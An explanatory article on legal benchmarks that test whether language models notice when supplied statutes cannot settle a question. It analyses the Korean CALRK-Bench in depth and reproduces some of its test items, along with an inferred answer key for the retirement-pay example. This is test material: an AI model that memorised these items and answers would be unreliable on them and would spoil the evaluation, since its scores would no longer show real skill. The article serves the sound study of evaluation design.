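# Testing whether language models recognise when supplied legal information is insufficient to answer a question

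## What it means for supplied law to be sufficient, and how a test can measure it

A large language model can answer a legal question using parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, or supplied context, which consists of statutes and sometimes the facts of a case that a person or search program puts in the prompt. Supplied context lets a reader check an answer against the provision behind it. But a statute can concern the right subject without settling the question, and a model may wrongly answer anyway.

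Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often this happens. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the responses. Most of the legal benchmarks for this problem date from 2026. In their basic design, researchers take a question that can be answered from a known set of provisions, withhold some or all of those provisions, and record whether the model declines, meaning it responds that the supplied text does not answer the question. The technical literature calls this abstaining.

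### One question, three prompts

For example, a shopper in Britain used a website to order a desk cut to measurements she gave. The desk arrived five days ago, she does not like it, and she asks whether she has a legal right to cancel. The answer is in the Consumer Contracts (Information, Cancellation and Additional Charges) Regulations 2013. Regulation 29 lets a consumer cancel an online purchase without giving a reason. Regulation 30 sets the time limit for goods at 14 days after delivery. Regulation 28 removes the right for goods made to the consumer's specifications, so she has no right to cancel under these regulations.

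A test can put that question to a model with three different selections of law.

| Condition | Regulations in the prompt | Where the text leads | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 27 to 30 | The desk falls under an exception | No, she cannot cancel |
| Partial | 29 and 30 only | A right to cancel, with nine days left | Decline |
| Insufficient | 14 (order buttons), 34 (refunds), 35 (returning goods) | Nothing on whether she may cancel | Decline |

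The partial prompt is the most likely to mislead a model, because regulation 29 reads like a complete rule. A model that applies it as written will tell the shopper they can cancel. Neither regulation 29 nor regulation 30 mentions the exception for made-to-measure goods. Regulation 27 does refer to it, by making the cancellation rules "subject to" regulations 6 and 28, so leaving regulation 27 in the partial prompt would give the model a clue that something was missing. The benchmark's designer decides how many such clues to leave in, which affects how hard the benchmark is.

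Sufficiency depends on the question, the supplied law and the facts. The law and the facts are sufficient for a question when a competent lawyer could reach the answer from them alone, and no omitted provision or fact would change it. If the shopper asks how long a seller has to pay a refund after a valid cancellation, the selection in the bottom row of the table becomes sufficient, because regulation 34 gives the time limit. If she writes only that she bought a desk online and wants to send it back, even the full regulations are insufficient, because the answer depends on whether the seller made the desk to her measurements.

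People without legal training are prone to omissions of that last sort. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people who handle their own cases may not know which facts matter and so leave them out of the prompt. It cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which, 41.1% of the time, models given prompts with missing details assumed values for those details without saying so and then answered.

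### How incomplete law reaches a model

A model usually receives incomplete law through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system stores documents cut into passages. When a user asks a question, a search program scores the passages by how well they match it, and the system copies the best-scoring ones into the prompt. The model then answers the question using those passages.

A passage can closely match a question without containing enough to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on the causes of 404 errors is highly relevant to that question but never names a laboratory. Relevant statutes are also hard to find. In *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), even the best search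 method tested on Korean fire-safety regulations placed only about 55% of the relevant provisions in its first ten results. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools built on retrieval-augmented generation hallucinated, meaning they stated something false or unsupported as fact, on 17% to 33% of queries. That figure combines failures to find the law with misreadings of law that the tools did find.

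Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to separate those faults in *Sufficient Context*, a paper largely from Google that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Later work starts from the paper's definition, under which a context C is sufficient for a question Q exactly when the information in C supports at least one plausible answer to Q. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a system can check for sufficiency while it is running.

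This definition is convenient, but Joren and colleagues acknowledge that a context can count as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong. In law this is a serious gap. Regulations 29 and 30 give a plausible answer for the shopper, so the definition, read literally, would class her partial prompt as sufficient. Legal tests need the stricter version that Joren and colleagues also give, under which the context must contain all the information necessary for a definitive answer.

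To apply their definition at scale, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-and-context pairs by hand and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, agreed with 93% of the labels. They then used it to classify the contexts in three sets of general-knowledge questions. It classified 55.4% of the contexts in one set, Musique, as insufficient. The larger models answered well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it was not.

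Adding passages also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions with no context and 52% with retrieved passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this fall is appropriate, since many of the passages contained the answer. The result for Gemma, a smaller Google model, is harder to justify. According to Rashtchian and Juan, it answered wrongly on 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

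One complication is that models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions whose context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to parametric knowledge and some of it to chance, since a guess on a yes/no question has an even chance of being right. Many legal questions, including the shopper's, are yes/no questions.

Those models date from 2024, but the bias has persisted in newer ones. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 openly available models on non-legal questions. Its design was more tightly controlled, pairing each question with two contexts that differed only in whether they included the key information. Most of the models erred towards answering. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, answered 23% of questions when the key information was absent and declined 7.5% when it was present. A few erred towards declining, such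 as Olmo 3 7B, which answered only 12% of the questions it should have declined and declined 48% of those it should have answered.

### Why law makes the judgement harder

Readers often cannot tell from a legal text alone that something is missing, whereas they can easily see that a passage fails to name a laboratory. An ordinary-looking term may be defined in another enactment. In the fire-safety regulations that Chae and colleagues used, for example, the method for measuring "floor area" is in a decree under the Building Act. Legislatures also delegate, stating a principle in an act and leaving the numbers to a subordinate decree, rule or technical standard. And an exception can appear a page away from a rule that doesn't mention it, as regulation 28 does.

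Court rulings cause a different difficulty, because they can settle what a provision means without changing its text. Suppose the shopper changes her mind the day after ordering, before the seller has cut any wood. The exception in regulation 28 covers goods "that are made" to her specifications, and nothing has been made yet. In *Möbel Kraft GmbH & Co. KG v ML* (2020), a furniture company sued a customer who had ordered a fitted kitchen at a trade fair and then refused delivery. The European Court of Justice held that the exception applies even if the seller has not begun production, as the consumer advice body ECC Nederland explains in *Cooling-off period for 'customised' products*. The court was interpreting an EU directive from which the British regulations derive, as the law firm FSP notes in *Change of heart*. A prompt containing every relevant regulation would still lack the ruling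 needed to settle the question, but a benchmark that counts only statutes as necessary would label that prompt sufficient.

There is also no natural limit to the law a question requires. The regulations define "sales contract" and "service" in a separate provision, and a strict reader could insist that the prompt include every such definition. Benchmark builders get round this by treating the provisions an expert relied on to answer the question as the required ones, or gold statutes. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) uses this approach to define the sufficient, partial and insufficient conditions of its Korean test. The method is workable, but it depends on what the expert chooses to cite, and a lawyer may not bother to cite a provision that every lawyer knows.

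Joren and colleagues use binary labels for context, as *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) observes, while a newer benchmark by Zhang and Wu grades evidence in five levels. Partial context is worth separating from insufficient context because models can be overconfident when they have most of the evidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) reports an experiment with questions that need a chain of three pieces of evidence. A model's raw confidence rose with every paragraph it was shown. With two of the three pieces, its confidence was 0.71 but its success rate was only 0.06. If confidence also rises with each added legal provision, a nearly complete set of statutes may mislead a model more than a set that lacks most of the relevant law.

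### What earlier tests assumed

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) has been the standard English-language test of legal reasoning for several years. It contains 162 tasks, many of them written by lawyers. In the tasks that ask for a legal outcome, the prompt always states the rule. One such prompt states that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of movable goods and that common law governs contracts for services and real estate, then asks which applies when Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. Five rule-recall tasks instead require the model to produce or recognise law from memory. Guha and colleagues included only questions with an objectively correct answer, leaving out those on which "reasonable minds may differ".

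Models now do very well on LegalBench. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, and the next two models also scored above 88%. Those scores show that a model can apply a rule it is given. They are little evidence of whether it would notice a missing rule, because the test seldom leaves one out. Demir makes the same complaint about legal datasets generally, saying that nearly all of them list the right answer among the options and penalise all mistakes equally.

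*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) is a partial exception. It pairs 607 non-disclosure agreements with 17 statements, such as one that some obligations survive the end of the agreement. For each pair, a system must decide whether the contract entails the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, so it gets credit for recognising missing information. But "not mentioned" is one of the three answers offered, and the system always has the whole contract, with no clause removed that would have changed the answer.

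The general-domain precursor of the newer tests is SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). It adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing set of answerable questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia articles. Paid writers composed each new question to be relevant to its paragraph, which also had to contain something that looked like an answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but does not name, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which appears in the same sentence. These planted decoys made up about half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions, for both machines and people. Unanswerable questions generated by a program were much easier to spot, so a legal benchmark that swaps in random statutes would prove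 little.

Two further findings from SQuAD 2.0 apply here. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the supposedly unanswerable questions and found that 7% did have an answer, so even a carefully built test includes some questions that it is wrong to decline. They also found that a program that declined every question scored 48.9 on their main measure (F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words), almost three-quarters of the 66.3 scored by the best system they tested.

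### Two error rates

The remedy is to count the two possible mistakes separately, each against its own total:

unsupported-answer rate = (items lacking needed information that the model answers) ÷ (all items lacking needed information)

needless-decline rate = (fully answerable items that the model declines) ÷ (all fully answerable items)

Zhang and colleagues call these over-answering and over-abstention. Demir's wrong-pick and false-abstention rates are the same quantities for multiple-choice questions.

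A single accuracy figure is not enough to show whether a model recognises that law is missing. A hypothetical test has 100 items, 50 with all the law needed to answer them and 50 with some of it missing. A response is correct if the model gives the right answer to a complete item or declines an incomplete one. Model A always answers and gets 45 of the complete items right. Model B always declines. Model C tries to tell the items apart. It answers 30 of the complete items correctly and 5 wrongly, declines the other 15, and declines 20 of the incomplete items. Accuracy is 45% for A and 50% for both B and C, so it does not distinguish C from a model that declines everything.

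| Model | Accuracy | Unsupported-answer rate | Needless-decline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always answers | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| B, always declines | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| C, tries to tell them apart | 50% | 60% | 30% |

The three models have almost the same accuracy. A different mix of items would raise the score of one of the two models that never check whether the supplied law is sufficient. If 80 of the 100 items were complete, model A would score 72% with the same skill, and if 80 were incomplete, model B would score 80%. The two error rates do not depend on the mix.

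Which error matters more depends on who is asking. Demir argues that a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, whereas a lawyer who gets a needless decline only has to do one more lookup. But a needless decline may end the inquiry for someone like the shopper, who has no lawyer or library.

Neither rate measures whether the answers to complete items were correct, so a benchmark must also report that. The formula above counts correct answers to incomplete items as unsupported, even when the model learned the law in training, because the user cannot verify them from the supplied text. Zhang and colleagues also report these answers separately, as "leakage" of internal knowledge.

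Some responses hedge by calling the context insufficient and then giving a substantive answer anyway. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) counts these as answers. Under this strict rule, a model would count as answering if it told the shopper that the regulations in the prompt might be incomplete but that she could probably cancel.

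## How a Korean benchmark builds sufficient, partial and insufficient questions

CALRK-Bench (Context-Aware Legal Reasoning in Korean Law) is a multiple-choice test published in March 2026 by Jung and colleagues at the Korean universities KAIST and Ajou. The model replies with a single letter, so there are no hedged responses to classify. The largest task, with 279 questions, tests whether a model can recognise when the statutes in its prompt are not enough to resolve a legal problem. Two smaller tasks of 100 questions each concern changes in the law over time.

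Jung and colleagues see practical advantages in using Korean law. Korea has a civil-law system, in which written statutes contain most of the rules. This makes it easier to list the provisions a question requires than in Britain or the United States, where more of the law is in court rulings.

### Finding questions that statutes alone can answer

The questions come from the consultation records of the Korea Legal Aid Corporation, which pair real legal questions with experts' answers. Jung and colleagues searched the records for the words "possible" and "permitted" and collected 205 question-and-answer pairs. Those words tend to pick out questions about whether the law allows something, so the answers can usually be reduced to "possible" or "impossible", which a later step depends on.

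They then removed every consultation whose answer referred directly to a court ruling, and any that contained words such as "judgment", "decision" or "Constitutional Court", which left 118. They did this because, when an answer rests on a ruling, the provisions cited in the ruling may also be necessary, which makes the list of required law uncertain. In the remaining consultations, a specific statute typically permits or forbids the act in question. The provisions the experts cited in them became the gold statutes.

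A word search can only find rulings that the expert mentioned, so an answer about the made-to-measure desk that cited regulation 28 but not the European ruling would pass. "Sufficient" in CALRK-Bench therefore means that the prompt contains everything the expert cited, in a consultation where the expert cited no ruling.

### Choosing wrong provisions that look right

The test also needs provisions that seem relevant but do not settle the question. These hard negatives serve as wrong options, and in the insufficient condition one of them is the only law in the prompt. For each gold statute, Jung and colleagues searched for real judgments that cite it and collected the other provisions cited in them. The two sides in a lawsuit often rely on different provisions, so a judgment may cite the gold statute alongside one that supports the opposing side. The search produced 731 candidates.

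Many provisions that appear in the same judgment would mislead nobody. To find the misleading ones, Jung and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning effort. They gave it each consultation question with different accompanying texts and had it conclude either "possible" or "impossible". They compared three conclusions:

- A is the conclusion from the question, the gold statute and the expert's answer.
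- B is the conclusion from the question and the gold statute.
- B_conf is the conclusion from the question and a candidate wrong provision.

A consultation stays in the benchmark only if GPT-5 reaches the same conclusion from the gold statute with and without the expert's answer. If the two conclusions differ, the gold statute may not support what the expert advised. This check also removed consultations that experts had answered under law that has since changed.

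A candidate provision stays in only if B_conf ≠ B, meaning that it leads GPT-5 to the opposite conclusion from the gold statute.

For the desk, the procedure would start by giving GPT-5 regulations 27 to 30 and a lawyer's advice, from which it should conclude that cancelling is impossible (A). It should conclude the same from the regulations alone (B), so the question passes. One candidate hard negative might be section 22 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which sets a 30-day limit for rejecting faulty goods. The shopper's desk is not faulty, but if GPT-5 takes the section to mean that she can send it back, B_conf is "possible" and the section qualifies. If GPT-5 still concludes "impossible", the researchers discard the section.

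Of the 731 candidates, 370 passed. Only 22 of the 118 consultations were left with usable hard negatives.

Neither check is conclusive. GPT-5 may reach the right conclusion from parametric knowledge, so A = B does not prove that the gold statute contains everything needed. It also does not prove that a consultation with several gold statutes needs all of them, which the partial condition assumes.

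The filter for B_conf is flawed because it made GPT-5 choose between "possible" and "impossible" even when the candidate provision left the question open. If GPT-5 assumes that something is impossible unless it sees a rule allowing it, then whenever the gold statute does allow it, every irrelevant provision would produce the opposite conclusion and pass as a hard negative. Jung and colleagues could have checked for this by also recording GPT-5's answer to each question with no statute, but their procedure has no such step. The filter kept 51% of the candidates, which is about what random guessing would produce, though a filter that worked properly could also keep half.

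### Turning 22 consultations into 279 questions

Each question gives the model a consultation and some "already referenced" law, then asks which provision it should consult next. One of the four options is always that no additional legal reference is needed. The condition determines what else the model sees.

| Condition | Law in the prompt | The other three options | Correct option | Questions |
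|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | All the gold statutes | Three hard negatives | No additional reference needed | 49 |
| Partial | Some of the gold statutes | A missing gold statute and two hard negatives | The missing gold statute | 107 |
| Insufficient | One hard negative | A gold statute and two other hard negatives | The gold statute | 123 |

Jung and colleagues turned 22 consultations into 279 questions, an average of nearly 13 each, by making several versions of each question with different hard negatives. Only a consultation with at least two gold statutes can produce a partial question, so the three conditions do not cover the same legal problems. If a model does worse in the partial condition, it may be partly because problems requiring several provisions are harder.

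### An example: retirement pay from a bankrupt company

In Jung and colleagues' example, someone retired without receiving their retirement pay, and the company has since entered bankruptcy proceedings. The retiree asks whether they must collect the money through the bankruptcy procedure or can receive it at any time as an "estate claim".

In a Korean bankruptcy, most creditors wait for the court to examine their claims, have the company's assets sold and distribute the proceeds. The trustee running the bankruptcy pays some debts, called estate claims, before the others and without that wait. The prompt supplies one provision, Article 475 of the Debtor Rehabilitation and Bankruptcy Act, which makes estate claims payable at any time outside the bankruptcy procedure. The model must choose one of four options.

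| Option | Content | Does it fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Debtor Rehabilitation and Bankruptcy Act, Article 473 | The scope of estate claims | Yes, it determines which debts are estate claims |
| B. Labor Standards Act, Article 36 | An employer must pay a retiring worker within 14 days | No, it shows that the money is late but not how to collect it from a bankrupt company |
| C. Commercial Act, Article 101 | The definition of a commission merchant, who trades in their own name on someone else's account | No, it has nothing to do with retirement pay |
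| D. No additional legal reference is needed | None | No, Article 475 does not indicate whether retirement pay is an estate claim |

The paper prints no answer key for this example, but we can infer that the answer is A. Article 475 sets out how the trustee pays estate claims, but the prompt doesn't establish whether retirement pay is one. In *Labor Issues Arising in the Context of Insolvency* (2019), the Korean insolvency lawyer Seok-Pyo Hong explains that employees' wages, severance pay and accident compensation are estate claims under Article 473(10). The Supreme Court of Korea (2022) reads the act the same way, so the retiree can ask for payment at any time. The example also has no condition label, but it fits the partial condition because Articles 473 and 475 together answer the question and the prompt contains only Article 475.

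This question is misleading in a similar way to the desk example. Article 475 seems to answer it fully if the reader assumes that retirement pay is an estate claim, and the retiree's wording encourages that assumption. A model that learned Article 473 in training might treat the supplied information as sufficient and choose D. It would be right about the retiree's position, but its answer would be marked wrong because nothing in the prompt establishes that retirement pay is an estate claim.

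Some wrong options are better decoys than others. Article 36 of the Labor Standards Act is a strong decoy because it covers money owed to a retiring worker, and Hong notes that an employer who breaks it can go to prison for up to three years. The definition of a commission merchant is a weak decoy because it is unrelated to retirement pay. If it went through the filter as described, GPT-5 must have reached the opposite conclusion about retirement pay after reading it, which looks more like a guess than the result of being misled.

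The correct option may also be too easy to find. The example gives the full text of Article 36 and Article 101 but only the heading of Article 473, "Scope of estate claims". Only option A contains the term "estate claim", which also appears in the retiree's question and in the supplied article. A model could choose A by matching words, without working out what was missing. However, this is a single translated example, and the other questions may not have the same flaw.

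A full answer might also need the Supreme Court's rule that if the company's remaining assets clearly cannot cover all the estate claims, the trustee pays each claim in proportion. A careful lawyer would probably mention this to the retiree, who might otherwise expect the full amount. The benchmark would count the rule as necessary only if the legal-aid expert had cited it.

### What the fixed option means

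Option D states that the supplied law is enough to resolve the consultation, so choosing it is not a way of declining to answer. In the partial and insufficient conditions, the model must reject it and name the missing provision.

To get credit on CALRK-Bench, a model must notice the gap and also pick the right provision to fill it, though it chooses from a short list. This takes more knowledge than declining to answer, because a person can see that Article 475 doesn't settle the retiree's question without knowing which article does. Some other tests have a "cannot be determined" option, which gives credit for noticing the gap alone.

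The model never answers the consultation either, so the task does not directly measure the unsupported-answer rate or the needless-decline rate. Choosing D in the partial or insufficient condition is the nearest equivalent of an unsupported answer, and choosing any statute in the sufficient condition, where no more law is needed, is the nearest equivalent of a needless decline.

Jung and colleagues report only accuracy for this task, so two different errors in the bankruptcy example both count as wrong. A model that chooses Article 36 has recognised that it needs more law but picked the wrong provision, while a model that chooses D has not recognised that need.

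Even a count of how often models chose D would be hard to interpret, because the option's full wording adds in brackets "unnecessary, or none of the other provisions is appropriate to reference". A model could choose D because it saw no gap, or because it saw that Article 475 is not enough but failed to realise that Article 473 would help, so none of the listed provisions seemed suitable.

A model can also answer correctly without judging whether the supplied law is sufficient. The prompt asks which provision the model should consult with the highest priority, which suggests that it needs to consult one. A model that followed this suggestion and always chose the most relevant-looking statute could answer all 230 partial and insufficient questions correctly and score 82% on the task, despite failing all 49 sufficient questions. A model's high score in the partial or insufficient condition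 is therefore weak evidence that it can judge sufficiency unless it also does well in the sufficient condition.

### How much 22 consultations can show

Questions from the same consultation share their facts and gold statutes. If a model misapplies the rules on estate claims, it may get every version of the retirement-pay question wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that the usual way of calculating a margin of error assumes independent questions, so the result is misleading when questions come in related groups. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all or none of each group right, each group provides only as much information as a single question.

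*GYROval* (2026), which concerns a test of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula from survey research for the loss of precision:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of questions in a group, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. For CALRK-Bench, n is about 12.7. Jung and colleagues do not report ρ, but if it were 0.2, the 279 questions would be as informative as about 84 independent ones. The margin of error around a score of 70% would then be roughly ±10 percentage points instead of ±5. If ρ were 1, the questions would be as informative as only 22 independent ones, and the margin would be about ±19 points.

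The standard statistical correction for grouped questions is unreliable with so few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, below which the corrected margins of error tend to be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found, using simulated data, that the correction fails in small evaluations. Jung and colleagues ran the GPT and Gemini models three times and averaged the results, which reduces the variation between runs but cannot show how the models would have done on a different 22 consultations.

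Jung and colleagues give two main reasons for the benchmark's small size. Experts had to check each case by hand, and clear changes in legal doctrine are rare. The full bench of the Korean Supreme Court, which can overturn precedents, issued only 498 decisions between 1993 and 2023. The second reason applies to the benchmark's other two tasks but not to the sufficiency task, since questions that statutes can answer are common. The sufficiency task is small because the filters removed most of the 205 consultations it started from. Jung and colleagues also point out that other legal benchmarks are of similar size.

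### The same model as filter and test-taker

GPT-5 helped select the questions and was then one of the models tested on them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined a similar practice, in which researchers use one model to filter a test to make it harder. Scores fell disproportionately for models built on the same base as the filtering model, and most of those models dropped several places in the rankings.

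The effect on GPT-5 is less clear, because the two checks may have opposite effects. B_conf ≠ B selects provisions that mislead GPT-5, which should make the test harder for it. A = B selects consultations on which GPT-5 gives consistent conclusions from the gold statute, which may make the test easier for it. GPT-5's task during filtering was also different, since it had to answer the consultation rather than choose the next provision. GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy on the sufficiency task, but its lead is poor evidence that it judges sufficiency better than other models do. Comparisons among models that took no part in the filtering are safer.

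Human review offers some protection against GPT-5's mistakes. The researchers checked everything language models generated for the dataset and dropped cases where the legal interpretation was ambiguous or the model's output was unstable. They also confirmed the correct answer and the options for every question. A law professor reviewed the task definitions and how the options were constructed, and a practising lawyer advised on them.

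This review matters most for hard negatives that are actually exceptions. A provision that reverses the conclusion may be a decoy, or it may be a limit on the gold statute that the expert did not mention, as regulation 28 limits the right to cancel in regulation 29. The filter does not distinguish between them, so only a reader who knows the law can. Jung and colleagues do not report how many questions their reviewers rejected or how often they disagreed. They suggest having several legal experts label the cases in future versions, which would allow disagreement to be measured.

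### Leaving out disputed law

Jung and colleagues excluded questions on which the law is controversial, so that every item would have a single defensible answer. This makes scoring more reliable, but the benchmark then leaves out a common reason why statutes are not enough to answer a question.

The retirement-pay question would have been excluded if the retiree had also asked whether they could at any time claim damages for the late payment. Hong describes how Korean lawyers disagreed about damages that build up after the declaration of bankruptcy. Lower civil courts generally treated them as estate claims, while the bankruptcy division of the Seoul Central District Court ranked them below ordinary claims. Both views had a basis in the text of the act. The Supreme Court later held that damages for the period after the declaration are estate claims, and that those from before it are ordinary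 bankruptcy claims.

A model with the whole act in its prompt, but not that ruling, should recognise that it lacks the information to answer the retiree's second question. CALRK-Bench cannot test this because it excludes consultations whose answers cite a ruling, and the only missing information it tests for is another statute.

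## What the Korean benchmark found, and whether more reasoning hurts

Jung and colleagues tested five models on the sufficiency questions. Two were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview (December 2025). The other three were openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B (July 2025). Alibaba trained the Instruct version to answer directly and the Thinking version to reason at length first. The researchers ran GPT-5 and Gemini at both minimal and low reasoning effort, which makes seven settings in total. Guessing among the four options would score 0.25.

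| Setting | Sufficient (49 questions) | Insufficient (123) | Partial (107) | All (279) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.885 | 0.753 | 0.717 | 0.762 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.973 | 0.756 | 0.651 | 0.754 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal effort | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.636 | 0.737 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 0.993 | 0.737 | 0.648 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.633 | 0.707 | 0.682 | 0.685 |
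| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.654 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.327 | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.677 |

There seem to be no published CALRK-Bench results for newer models. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) included CALRK-Bench in an audit of 53 legal benchmarks, but it checked what each benchmark records about dates and did not run any models on CALRK-Bench.

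Jung and colleagues conclude that models do well when they have all the law they need and much worse when some of it is missing. This is true of five of the seven settings, but Llama and Qwen3 Instruct did worst on questions that came with enough law, because they often asked for another statute they didn't need.

Scores drop in the other five settings partly because the partial and insufficient questions also require the model to pick the right statute out of three. GPT-5 scored almost exactly 0.75 on the insufficient questions. This does not show that it missed any gaps, because a model that noticed every gap and then picked the right statute three times in four would also score 0.75.

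The comparison between partial and insufficient questions is fairer, since both offer one right statute and two wrong ones. Six of the seven settings scored lower on the partial questions, and the difference was largest for GPT-5 at low effort (0.651 against 0.756). We would expect this if a nearly complete set of statutes is more misleading than an irrelevant one, but the evidence is weak because the consultations behind the partial questions may be harder.

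### What the accuracy figures leave out

Jung and colleagues report only accuracy for this task, so their results do not show how many wrong answers came from treating incomplete law as sufficient and how many from choosing the wrong statute as the one needed. For their task on why court judgments change, they chart which wrong options each model chose most often. Anyone could count the wrong options chosen on the sufficiency questions by rerunning them with the published code.

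The scores only put limits on how often a model accepted incomplete law as sufficient. On sufficient questions, the correct answer is "no additional legal reference is needed", so accuracy is the rate at which the model judged the law to be enough. On the other questions that answer is always wrong, so a model cannot have chosen it more often than it made mistakes. GPT-5 at low effort got 34.9% of the partial questions wrong, so it accepted incomplete law on between 0% and 34.9% of them.

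### The claim that reasoning lowers accuracy

Jung and colleagues argue that more reasoning makes models worse at partial questions. They suggest that a model with part of the law reasons its way to an early conclusion, or becomes overconfident, instead of recognising that something is missing. Their evidence is four comparisons:

| Comparison | Partial accuracy | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|
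| GPT-5, minimal to low effort | 0.717 to 0.651 | About 7 fewer right |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct to Thinking | 0.757 to 0.654 | 11 fewer |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, told to reason step by step | 0.757 to 0.720 | 4 fewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 0.682 to 0.664 | 2 fewer |

All four results are in the same direction, but the list omits Gemini, whose score rose from 0.636 to 0.648, or by about one question, between minimal and low effort.

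Several of these changes are small enough to be noise. Each comparison uses the same 107 questions, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Qwen3 Instruct got four fewer questions right when it reasoned step by step. The evidence for a real effect would be strongest if only four answers had changed, but even then all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight. Llama's loss of two questions and Gemini's gain of one are even weaker evidence.

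The loss of 11 questions between the Qwen3 versions is more likely to be real, but that depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which the paper does not report. If 15 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. If 26 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the net loss would be the same, but chance would produce it about 12% of the time. GPT-5's loss of about seven is uncertain for the same reason. These calculations also treat the questions as independent, which makes chance seem a less likely explanation than it is, because all the questions come from at most 22 consultations.

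Even if the GPT-5 result is real, it compares only the two lowest effort settings tested. Jung and colleagues ran GPT-5 at medium and high effort on a different task, deciding when a changed law applies. Accuracy on that task rose with each increase in effort, from 0.327 at minimal to 0.630 at high. They give no medium or high scores for sufficiency. They also used GPT-5 at minimal effort to select the sufficiency questions, which may have raised or lowered its score at that setting.

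Their averages do not support their further claim that overall accuracy on the sufficiency task tends to fall as reasoning effort rises. GPT-5 fell from 0.762 to 0.754, but Gemini rose from 0.737 to 0.748, and Qwen3 Thinking scored 0.720, compared with 0.677 for Qwen3 Instruct.

### The two Qwen3 versions compared in full

Qwen3 has the largest drop on partial questions, but its results look quite different when the other conditions are included. Each Qwen3 version ran once, so we can convert its scores back into whole numbers of questions.

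| Result | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: judged the law to be enough (right) | 16 of 49 | 43 of 49 |
| Sufficient: asked for a statute it did not need (wrong) | 33 of 49 | 6 of 49 |
| Partial: chose the missing statute (right) | 81 of 107 | 70 of 107 |
| Partial: accepted the law or chose a wrong statute | 26 of 107 | 37 of 107 |
| Insufficient: chose the needed statute (right) | 92 of 123 | 88 of 123 |
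| Insufficient: accepted the law or chose a wrong statute | 31 of 123 | 35 of 123 |

The Thinking version answered 11 fewer partial questions and 4 fewer insufficient ones correctly than the Instruct version, but 27 more sufficient ones. The Instruct version asked for more law on two-thirds of the sufficient questions, where it already had everything it needed. Asking for more law so often raises its score on partial questions whether or not it notices a gap, so its 0.757 on those questions, the highest of the seven settings, is poor evidence that it recognises incomplete law.

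A better measure of recognition is the difference between how often a model accepts complete law and how often it accepts incomplete law. The larger the difference, the better the model tells the two apart. We know exactly how often each version accepts complete law, and the limits described above are enough to show which version has the larger difference.

The Thinking version tells complete from partial law better than the Instruct version, however their mistakes on partial questions divide between choosing the wrong statute and accepting incomplete law. The Instruct version accepted complete law 33% of the time. At best, all 26 of its mistakes on partial questions were wrong choices of statute and it never accepted incomplete law, which would make the difference between the two acceptance rates 33 percentage points. The Thinking version accepted complete law 88% of the time. At worst,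 all 37 of its mistakes came from accepting incomplete law, a rate of 35%, which would make the difference 53 points.

The Thinking version isn't necessarily the safer model for every user. It may well have treated incomplete law as sufficient more often than the Instruct version did, and someone who worries only about unsupported answers could reasonably prefer a model that nearly always asks for more. We also can't attribute the whole difference to reasoning, because Alibaba trained the two versions separately.

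GPT-5 shows a milder version of the same trade-off. Moving from minimal to low effort, it gained nearly 9 points on sufficient questions and lost nearly 7 on partial ones. The limits are too wide to say which setting better distinguishes complete from partial law, since the difference lies between 60 and 89 points at minimal effort and between 62 and 97 at low effort. But if GPT-5 had become more willing to accept the law in general, its score on insufficient questions should also have fallen, and that score barely changed, from 0.753 to 0.756. Only its score on partial questions, where it had some of the right law, fell. This is the best evidence for Jung and colleagues' explanation, though it rests on about seven questions.

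### Reasoning and missing information in other tests

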